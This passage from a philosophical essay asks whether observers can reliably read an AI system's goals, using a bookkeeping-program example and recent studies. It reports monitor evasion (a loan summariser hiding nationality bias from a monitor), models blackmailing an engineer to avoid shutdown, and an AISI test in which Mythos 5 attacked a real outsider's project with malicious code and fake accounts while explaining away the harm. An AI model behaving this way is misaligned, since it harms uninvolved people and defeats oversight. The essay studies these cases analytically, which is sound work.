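Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a painting, the painting to a piano and the piano to the parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems.

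A consistent ranking alone doesn't show that a model wants anything. Someone who always picked the option with the longer description would also produce a ranking without cycles. Two other results are better evidence of goals. Larger models tended to value intermediate steps according to how likely they were to lead to a good outcome, and this pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic. The largest models also chose their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. But these were hypothetical choices, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that preferences measured this way need not govern what a model does.

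In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' answers depend on the form of a question. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or changed whether the model should reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A forced choice can also make a trivial leaning look like a preference, and Khan and colleagues found that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not hold up when a model could say that it was indifferent between two outcomes.

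To judge whether models are less stable than people, we would need to know how much people's own answers change when someone reverses the options. Differences between countries make a striking comparison, but they don't measure this. Survey opinions also differ from goals, though the two should be connected if the model has a settled outlook.

A study of moral choices shows how easily a prompt's wording can mislead an observer. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more utilitarian than its other models, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats their experiment with four models and four wordings of each dilemma. When the runaway trolley problem was reworded to be less familiar and less leading, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer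 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as the reasoning models did. The difference had come largely from the prompt, though reasoning models still gave more utilitarian answers to some other prompts.

Later work suggests that both sides are partly right. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which models worked and asked them to rank 50 outcomes from different areas of life. The overall ranking stayed mostly the same, but values within the more subjective categories changed a good deal, as did exchange rates, which measure how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Rankings of 15 countries on six traits also changed.

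Exchange rates may be less stable than rankings partly because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that a model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly. They assumed that the value of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

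*N* = e^((*b*_Japan − *b*_US)/*a*)

A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference of 2.3*a* between the two values of *b*. A change of only 0.7*a* in that difference would double or halve the rate. A small shift in answers can thus change the rate greatly while leaving most of the ranking the same.

Some broad preferences seem to recur. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic found, in several kinds of experiment, that its Claude 4 models avoided harmful tasks and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Anthropic tries to instil roughly these preferences, so they are the easiest to guess in advance. An observer might predict quite confidently that the bookkeeping program won't help Ben forge a receipt, but it would be much riskier to predict how long the program will let Ben delay because he is ill, when Carl needs the money.

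### Mistakes without a goal

If an AI system does something its users didn't want, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have made a mess of pursuing the right one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish these by running the same task many times. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. The share of error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

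Suppose two programs each write to the wrong man 20 per cent of the time. The first always gets the same fifth of the debts backwards and the rest right. All its error is bias, so its incoherence is zero. The second has a one-in-five chance of writing to the wrong man on each debt. If we score a correct letter as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average score on each debt is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 80 per cent. An observer could learn which debts the first program gets wrong, and might look for a motive, but could learn only how often the second one fails.

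Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on problems where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because those problems were harder, since even on the same question, errors were more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were if anything less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance, but this usually isn't possible for actions such as sending a letter.

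Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like most of those they tested, which had known right answers and where they believed training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They say bias could come to dominate where training had rewarded the wrong thing. The models they tested were also much weaker than the strongest ones available by the end of 2026, and the results are hard to extrapolate because model size had mixed effects.

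These results need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models are coherent, because the two studies measure different things. A model can give closely related answers to 16 questions about one patient and still make its few mistakes on a long programming task at random. Random errors are less likely to come from a hidden aim, but an observer might mistake them for signs of one. Later behavior can help distinguish the two. If the program writes to Carl by accident, its next letter will probably go to Ben, whereas a program that wants Carl to pay will write to Carl again.

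### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they raise problems for tests based on prediction. One such test, from MacDermott and colleagues, treats a system as more directed at a goal the better we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues that goal as well as it can. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese scores much higher than one that wanders at random.

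But if there is no cheese in the maze, or if every route leads to the same place, wandering at random is as good a way as any of pursuing cheese. A mouse in such a maze can score zero on the test, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this doesn't mean it has no interest in cheese. Similarly, if no administrator ever tries to take control of a program's server, the program's good behaviour is very little evidence that it wouldn't try to stop one.

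The problem is harder with two mice. If the first mouse sees the second turn away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse needs a theory of how the second thinks, which may include a theory of how the first thinks. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable, and that a score for goal-directedness really measures how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

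An interpretationist can accept much of this. Dennett already allowed observers to choose between patterns according to their purposes, and an observer's choice of model doesn't determine whether its predictions come true. If one colleague expects the program to write to Ben and another expects it to write to Carl, the next letter will support one prediction over the other. The objection still counts against reporting a single number for how goal-directed a program is. It also means that observers have to create situations where different goals would lead to different actions. Tom Everitt and others have suggested measuring a system's abilities separately and then seeing how fully it uses them, which would help distinguish a weak goal from a lack of ability.

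### What the goals belong to

A colleague who reads the bookkeeper's goal knows whose goal it is, but a goal read from a language model could belong to any of several things. One is the trained model, the fixed set of weights that a company runs for all its users. Another is a single conversation, in which those weights process a particular text. A third is a persona, a character the model takes on, such as a helpful assistant. The same persona may appear in many conversations, and a prompt can sometimes replace it with another.

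Suppose Carl asks the program to collect his money from Ben, while Ben, in another conversation, asks the same program to help him put off paying. If the goals belong to the trained model, it seems to have contradictory goals, that Ben pay and that he not pay. Attributing the goals to the conversations removes the contradiction, because there are then two agents with opposed goals. If a preference for honest letters appeared in both conversations, it would make more sense to attribute that preference to the persona or the trained model.

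Smolin and Wilder studied part of this question for beliefs. They took 30 cases in each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, begin reasoning about each case five times. From each beginning, they sampled five estimates of the probability. Roughly half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the beginnings. They also predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions. Predictions were usually better when both came from the same beginning, but answers from a different one still helped. So conversations with the same model tend to share beliefs, but can also differ because their reasoning happened to go differently.

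*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reaches a similar view of preferences, and suggests thinking of a model as having a family of stances that depend on context. None of these studies has followed a goal across conversations the way Smolin and Wilder followed beliefs.

It could matter morally whether the beliefs and goals belong to the trained model or to something that exists only during one conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude end conversations that caused it "distress". In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue that using this option could be like an unintended suicide. That worry makes sense if the one who suffers exists only as long as the conversation does. If the trained model is what suffers, ending a conversation is more like hanging up the phone.

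Whether the program's goals belong to the trained model or to each conversation also affects what counts as a track record. A colleague who has worked with the human bookkeeper for a year has a year's evidence about one person. A firm that has used the program for a year has evidence from thousands of conversations, most of which began with no memory of the others. If the goals belong to the trained model, all of this is evidence about the agent that will handle Ben's debt tomorrow. If they belong to each conversation, the firm has been observing very similar agents, and it will have only a few letters from the one that handles Ben's debt.

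## What makes people readable, and whether AI systems share it

A new colleague could read the bookkeeper fairly well from a few letters because he would already know a lot about people. He would expect her to want to keep her job, to mean roughly what she says, and to stop chasing Ben once Ben has paid. If step 3 is right and systematic inner structure doesn't make such expectations reliable, something else must. Philosophers have suggested that evolution made people sensible, that people resemble one another, and that they train one another to be predictable. People can also ask one another when they aren't sure. All of this could also be true of minds with systematic structure, and some of it may depend on that structure. But we can test step 5 by checking whether AI systems have anything comparable.

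### Selection for sensible behaviour

Dennett distinguishes between knowing how to use a method of prediction and knowing why it works. If there were people whose lives astrologers could predict, we could learn the method from the astrologers, who might have no idea why it worked. His short explanation of why the intentional stance works on people is evolution. An animal that didn't want to avoid being eaten, or was usually wrong about where the lions were, would leave few descendants. So we can assume that a stranger wants to avoid pain, without expecting them to have a further reason.

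This explanation doesn't require systematic structure. Dennett notes that the intentional stance works on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. It even works on apple trees, as in the advice that people who get late spring storms should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. Nobody thinks an apple tree can rearrange its thoughts. But clams and apple trees have only a few fixed goals, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for a particular debt between Ben and Carl. At most it gave people a general ability to take on new goals, and that ability may well depend on reusable parts.

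Training is a little like natural selection, since it keeps changes to a network that improve its score. It is more like the way desire works in an account that Dennett attributes to followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In that account, someone wants ice cream if eating it has been rewarding in the past, which makes them likely to seek it out again. Developers can know far more about a model's reward history than anyone knows about a person's. They also have reason to make their models easy to understand, as designers of thermostats do.

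However, training can reward only what evaluators can detect. A lion will eat an antelope that wrongly thinks it is safe, whether or not anyone notices the mistake, but a bookkeeping program that sends a letter to the wrong man will get a good score if nobody checks the letter against the ledger.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers deliberately rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which produced the biased decisions without alerting the monitor. It may have planned to hide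 what it was doing, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle it. Someone who read a few summaries would probably have thought the model cared about creditworthiness.

Natural selection can also make animals harder to read. Stick insects look like twigs because predators ate the ones that didn't. Evolution therefore gives us reason to expect that animals will pursue their own interests sensibly, but not that they will let others see what they are doing.

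Another difficulty is that training covers only some of the situations a model will face. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model never had to use tools or act on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations it fell back on patterns in the text it had first learned from, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. If so, an observer who knew exactly what the developers had rewarded would still not have predicted the blackmail.

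### Minds like our own

There are two main accounts of how people read minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers and psychologists think that people apply a theory, a network of everyday laws about how beliefs and desires lead to action. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended the alternative, simulation theory. On this account, to predict whether the bookkeeper will telephone Ben when a letter comes back, we imagine being in her position, with her beliefs and wants, and let our own decision-making run without acting on the result. If we decide to telephone, we expect her to do the same. We don't need to know how people make decisions, because we use our own decision-making to predict hers.

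Simulation could succeed whatever structure human minds have, provided it is much the same in everyone. Shared gaps in ability would do little harm, because if no one can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", no one will expect anyone else to follow it. This makes simulation theory useful to a defender of step 3, but it doesn't show that systematic structure is unnecessary, because two people who both think in reusable parts would also be good at simulating each other.

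The philosopher Richard Grandy made a similar point about interpretation. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we assume that other people's beliefs are mostly true. Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which we assume that their beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as ours are. Suppose the bookkeeper glances at a smudged entry and says that Carl owes money, when in fact Ben does. Under the principle of charity, we might look for some sense in which she is right, whereas under the principle of humanity we can say that she misread the entry, because we would probably have misread it too.

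Eyal and colleagues found that imagining someone's perspective doesn't reliably improve accuracy, which is some evidence against simulation theory. A simulation theorist could reply that people simulate one another all the time without trying, so telling them to do it adds nothing.

Which account is right matters for step 5. If people apply a theory, they could learn a different one for AI systems, as a zoologist learns how bees behave. If they simulate, their only model is their own minds, so their success depends on how similar an AI system is to them. People probably do some of both, so they may be able to learn to read AI systems, but their untrained impressions would be unreliable wherever those systems differ from people.

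Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that GPT-4o has no point of view to simulate. On her account, empathising with someone means taking up their point of view, and GPT-4o has no emotions, values, interests or needs that could form one. She contrasts it with Sarah, an environmental activist choosing between staying in her coastal community and leaving to study law. We can understand why Sarah is torn because both choices serve things she cares about. GPT-4o, according to Currie, has no preference about what happens to it and produces the word "love" only because the word is statistically related to other words.

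Currie may be right that we can't share a model's feelings, but a goal, in the sense of a state of affairs that an agent tends to bring about, need not involve feelings. Part of her evidence is GPT-4o's reports about itself, which are weak evidence if they are only word statistics. She also accepts that we can empathise with characters in novels, whose wants we work out from the traits the author gave them. If a language model reliably played one character, we might be able to read that character in the same way, whether or not the model felt anything.

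People who talk to each other also share what linguists call common ground, knowledge that each can take for granted. When the bookkeeper tells her colleague to "chase Ben", she doesn't need to explain that he should write to Ben rather than run after him. Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that language models have no stable representation of common ground, so a user can't be sure which assumptions a model is using.

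He also makes the much broader claim that we can never generalise from tests of a large neural network. He imagines a calculator that looks up every product in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. Similarly, he says, a complete theory of a neural network would be a list of billions of weights, too complex to support any general prediction. This argument seems to rule out predicting people too. A complete list of the connections in a person's brain would be at least as unwieldy, yet we can predict that she will stop at a red light. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting models' decisions in new settings also counts against his claim.

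### Drives, beliefs and actions

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to know when an AI system is trying to deceive someone, which requires knowing what the system believes and wants. They adopt a version of Dennett's view of belief, and describe beliefs, desires and actions as three corners of a triangle. If we know two, we can often work out the third.

We usually know what an animal wants. Biologists joke about the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), which explain most of what animals do. Suppose a dog that hasn't eaten all day walks past a covered bowl of meat. We are confident that it wants food, so we conclude that it doesn't know the meat is there. Smith and colleagues argue that we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, so we can infer much less from its actions.

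For example, if the bookkeeping program writes to Carl for the money, it may want the borrower to pay and believe that Carl is the borrower. Or it may know that Ben is the borrower and want Carl to pay anyway. A human bookkeeper could make the same mistake or have the same odd aim. But we would know what else she was likely to want, such as her salary and a quiet life, and could ask whether the odd aim would serve any of those wants. Smolin and Wilder's prompts mostly supplied the desires, which is probably one reason the beliefs were so easy to read.

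A language model's early training rewarded it for predicting text well, but that doesn't necessarily make prediction its basic drive. Smith and colleagues compare calling prediction the model's basic drive to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Genetic fitness may explain a dog's desires, but the dog isn't thinking about its genes.

Models' beliefs are also harder to determine than those of people or animals, because they depend so much on context. Suppose we want to find out whether the program believes that Ben owes the money, so we add a note to its instructions saying that he has already paid. If it then tells Carl that the debt is settled, its belief may have changed. It may also be playing along with what it takes to be fiction, or telling Carl something it doesn't believe. Smith and colleagues say that these cases are difficult to tell apart, which makes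 it hard to test what a model believes.

With people, the most convincing evidence of deception is often an action that contradicts what they say. Someone who tells a burglar that there is no money in the house, and then moves a vase in front of the safe, reveals that she is lying. A model that only holds conversations can contradict itself, but it can only make statements, and nothing marks one statement as more sincere than another. The bookkeeping program is easier to read in this respect because it can also send letters and move money.

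Even an action whose purpose looks clear can have a simple cause. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. We could test the program in a similar way. If it tells Ben that Carl is about to sue, and keeps saying so after Ben mentions that he just had lunch with Carl and heard otherwise, the threat looks more like a habit than a strategy.

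Smith and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop describing models in terms of beliefs and wants. A programmer might notice that Google's Gemini "thinks" she is using one piece of software when she is using another, correct it, and get the result she wanted. This works because she can safely assume Gemini is trying to do the job she gave it. When a model's goal is in doubt, it is much less clear how to proceed.

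### How people make themselves readable

In *Mindshaping* (2013), the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people can attribute beliefs and desires accurately only because they first shape one another's minds. They imitate and teach one another, and disapprove of anyone who behaves strangely. Most accounts of mindreading start with people who are hard to predict and ask how others read them, which Zawidzki thinks overlooks how much work people do to become predictable. By the time the bookkeeper starts her job, she has spent years learning from other people how debts and apologies work and what they expect of a bookkeeper, which is partly why her colleague finds her easy to read.

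Huebner (2013), in a review of *Mindshaping*, compares this to Nietzsche's remark that people had to become "uniform, like among like, regular, and accordingly predictable" before they could make promises. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* discusses a related view from the philosopher Victoria McGeer, that folk psychology is a practice with norms, through which people regulate their own and one another's states of mind. When a colleague tells the bookkeeper, "You said you wanted Ben to pay, so why haven't you written to him?", he is describing her and also holding her to what she said.

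*Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* lists three conditions that mindshaping must meet to explain mindreading. It must shape minds and not just behaviour, it must not depend on mindreading, and it must make mindreading manageable. The second condition looks the hardest to meet, since a teacher who corrects a pupil usually needs some idea of what the pupil was trying to do. Zawidzki answers that shaping started from simpler abilities that people share with other species. A child can copy an adult, or an adult can scold a child for taking food, without either having a theory of what the other believes.

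People also shape themselves. In *First-person Folk Psychology*, de Bruin examines how well the mindshaping view fits with the idea that people regulate their own behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to themselves. Dennett describes one way this could work. Putting a desire into words often makes it more specific, but once we have said it, we have a reason to want exactly that, if we are people of our word. Once the bookkeeper has told Carl "by Friday", she has a reason to care about Friday, and her colleague can rely on it.

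Mindshaping would explain why people read the aims of public actions so much better than passing thoughts, since nobody can enforce norms about unseen thoughts. It does less to support step 3. People can use the norm that whoever borrows money should repay it only if they can apply it to Ben when Ben is the borrower and to Carl when Carl is. Dennett's promises also require a language in which "Ben will repay Carl" and "Carl will repay Ben" mean different things. So mindshaping may make people readable partly by using the abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to explain.

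### Training a character

Developers shape their models much more directly than parents shape their children. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document used in training that describes how the model should act. The earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons behind them. If Claude reliably acted on those reasons, people could use the constitution to predict its behavior, much as they can predict a bookkeeper's behavior from knowing what a bookkeeper is supposed to do.

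Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of training a model to behave well. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

| Examples used in training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
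| The AI resists them and talks about its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The model learned surprisingly little from thousands of examples in which an AI did the right thing in almost the same situation. Examples that also included good reasons worked far better. Examples of advice, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, worked best for their size. Training on them still changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself, and about 3 million tokens achieved as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

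This nearly meets the condition that shaping should affect minds and not just behaviour. Training on situations like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but had little effect elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did better on a broader set of tests. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later rounds.

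Training a model on examples alone does not determine which values it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then trained them on the same examples. The models could learn different values from those examples, depending on which documents they had been given. Someone who saw only the examples, and saw two such models follow them perfectly, could not have told which values each model would apply elsewhere.

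Character training doesn't always carry over to new situations, even when it includes reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best on a few tests, so their results are compatible with this. But a person who reads Claude's constitution, or talks to Claude for an hour, can't yet assume that Claude will show the same character in a long and unfamiliar task.

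Mindshaping in people also continues throughout life. If the bookkeeper breaks her word, Carl will complain and her colleagues will trust her less, which gives her a reason to keep it next time. The bookkeeping program has a weaker version of this. A promise it makes to Carl stays in the text it is working from and can influence its later letters in that conversation. But if a new conversation starts without a record of the promise, the promise can't influence the letters the program writes there. The company may lose customers over broken promises and retrain the program, but that will affect only future versions.

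### Asking and correcting

When people can't work out what someone wants, they can ask. Couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiments predicted each other's opinions better after asking about them. Asking works because the person who answers is also the person who will act, and because most people try to do roughly what they say. People can also correct each other. If the bookkeeper is chasing the wrong man, her colleague can show her the ledger, and she will stop. Because people can ask and correct, a misreading or a mistake does little harm, provided someone notices it in time.

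In July 2026, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave researchers a chance to study whether the same approach works on a language model. The institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

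Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" created for the test, so it might have been mistaken about whether they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In each run, they then either let the model continue its task or asked it whether an attack would harm anyone and whether it was within the limits of the test.

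After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Correction therefore worked in one sense, because an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but correction by supplying facts failed. A human bookkeeper who learned that Carl was the borrower would stop chasing Ben without being told "do not write to Ben". We rely on people to draw such conclusions, and we couldn't list in advance everything they shouldn't do.

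Asking Mythos 5 worked less well, since its answers were a poor guide to its actions. The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the model did not call the attack harmful and then carry it out in the same run. People are also inconsistent in this way. A driver who says in a survey that speeding is dangerous may well speed when she is late for work. But people have learned over many years to expect this of drivers, and anyone who relied on Mythos 5's sensible answers would have had no such experience to draw on.

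Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it was more likely to suspect that someone was testing its conduct. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

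Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote down. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers often use such assistants, so the file doesn't show that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, although they admit this is hard to establish.

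An interpretationist might say that Mythos 5 was quite readable after all, since "It wants to get the data, and will explain away anything that stands in its way" would have predicted the attacks well. That seems right, but people arrived at this reading after the incident, with dozens of repeated runs and access to the model's private reasoning. Observers who asked the model a direct question, as they would ask a colleague, would have reached a different one.

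The researchers also ran 100 other simulated scenarios with eight models, and the results show that good behaviour can be misleading. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. But when Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Someone who looked only at the attacks might think GPT-5.5 was more scrupulous than Opus 5, which attacked in 1 per cent of runs. The American officers in Afghanistan made the same kind of mistake about the civilians who didn't call.

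### What models learn from human text

Optimists about step 5 can reply that language models are more like people than this suggests. To predict human writing, a network has to learn how people's words and actions follow from what they believe and want, because so much writing is about this. Further training then selects one character, a helpful assistant, from the many that the network can imitate. Anthropic has proposed a theory of this sort, the "persona selection model", to explain why modern training tends to produce AI systems that seem human. If it is right, models have learned the patterns that make people readable without having had a childhood or a body.

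Kutasov and colleagues' results give this view some support. Stories about well-behaved AIs made Claude less likely to misbehave in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything similar. We would expect this if Claude had picked up a general idea of what an AI character is like. Current models also behave well most of the time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most of them seemed pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones.

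But a model can imitate a pattern without having whatever keeps the pattern stable in people. The bookkeeper remains honest on a bad day partly because she has a reputation to protect and will remember tomorrow what she did today. A model that has learned to write like an honest bookkeeper may have nothing that plays the same role. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as if its good behavior depended on the name. Being called by the wrong name wouldn't make a person more likely to sabotage her colleagues' research.

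Human writing also contains plenty of excuses and self-deception, so a model that inherits human patterns will inherit some of those. This is not entirely bad for observers, because people are used to spotting excuses. Many readers would recognise one when Mythos 5 noted that it might be disturbing a real user and then decided that the situation was "presumably staged". However, they could recognise it only because the model had written it down, and only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Lindsey reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

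## Whether high stakes call for stronger evidence

Suppose the firm can still tell, 99 times out of 100, what the bookkeeping program is trying to do. According to step 6, that is good enough for deciding what to trust the program with. It probably is if the program drafts reminders that a clerk checks, but probably not if it can move Carl's life savings unchecked. The program and the firm's skill at reading it are the same in both cases, and only the harm a mistake could do has changed.

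### How much error to tolerate

Dennett's two bettors show how much the cost of a mistake can matter. At even odds, Jones did well although he was wrong a third of the time, and he could beat the more accurate Brown by betting faster. If a correct bet still wins £1 but a wrong one loses £10, Jones loses an average of £2.67 per bet, and betting faster only increases his losses. Brown, who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, still gains an average of 45 pence per bet.

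Dennett adds that people seldom choose how much error to accept, because evolution and culture have mostly settled it for them. He cites an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, whereas an anteater treats a patch of ants as a single mass. If Dennett is right, people's readiness to settle on a reading of someone probably suits the dangers of ordinary social life, but it may not suit a program that handles thousands of accounts at once.

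Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid weighing this danger. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

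The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the bookkeeping program. Suppose that letting it make a payment unsupervised saves *b* if the firm has read its goal correctly and costs *L* if it hasn't. If *q* is the chance of a misreading, the firm gains on average only if (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *qL*, which means that *q* must be less than *b*/(*b* + *L*). If each payment saves £10 of a clerk's time, the limits are:

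| Loss from a misreading | Highest tolerable chance of a misreading |
|---|---|
| £10 | 1 in 2 |
| £200 | 1 in 21 |
| £10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| £10 million | about 1 in a million |

A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £10 million should be even stricter. But refusing to act can also do harm, since Carl may wait months for his money while a clerk checks every payment. Inductive risk is therefore not a general argument for caution, and where mistakes do little harm, it is a reason to trust the program early.

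The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. On this view, a tester would tell the firm that the program is 98 per cent likely to have the goals it seems to have, and the firm would decide how to act. Heather Douglas replied in 2000 that the choices begin earlier, when scientists decide what to record as evidence. She discussed studies in which pathologists looked for tumours in the livers of rats given dioxin and disagreed about the same slides. Someone had to decide how to count the borderline ones. Testers face the same problem if the program sends Ben a letter that is misleading but not quite false.

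### Stakes and the goal itself

None of this means that the program's goals depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Some versions of interpretationism come close to implying that they do. Suppose a system has a goal whenever attributing one lets us predict it well enough, and "well enough" becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Then the bookkeeper could stop wanting Ben to repay Carl just because her employer had more to lose. That can't be right, since nothing about her has changed. Dennett can avoid this result because he thinks a rough pattern and a finer one can both be real, and the stakes affect only which one we should use. A realist avoids it even more easily, since the state in her head is the same whatever the stakes.

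The philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance helps explain what higher stakes change. As Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede explain in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, whereas accepting something means treating it as settled enough to act on, which depends on the stakes. Friedman and Duede apply this to language models, but it also describes the people who read them. A colleague can believe that the program wants Ben to repay Carl and accept this when she lets it write a letter, but refuse to accept it when she would have to hand over the firm's bank password, without changing her mind about the program. The size of the account gives her a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to think that the program is hiding something.

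An agent may behave differently when it has more at stake. A bookkeeper who is honest with £50 may steal £5 million, because only the larger sum tempts her. Even a long record of honesty with small sums may therefore be poor evidence of how she would handle large ones.

### Three million trials

A simple calculation shows how much testing the strictest limit would take. Suppose the program fails on a share *p* of its tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

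(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

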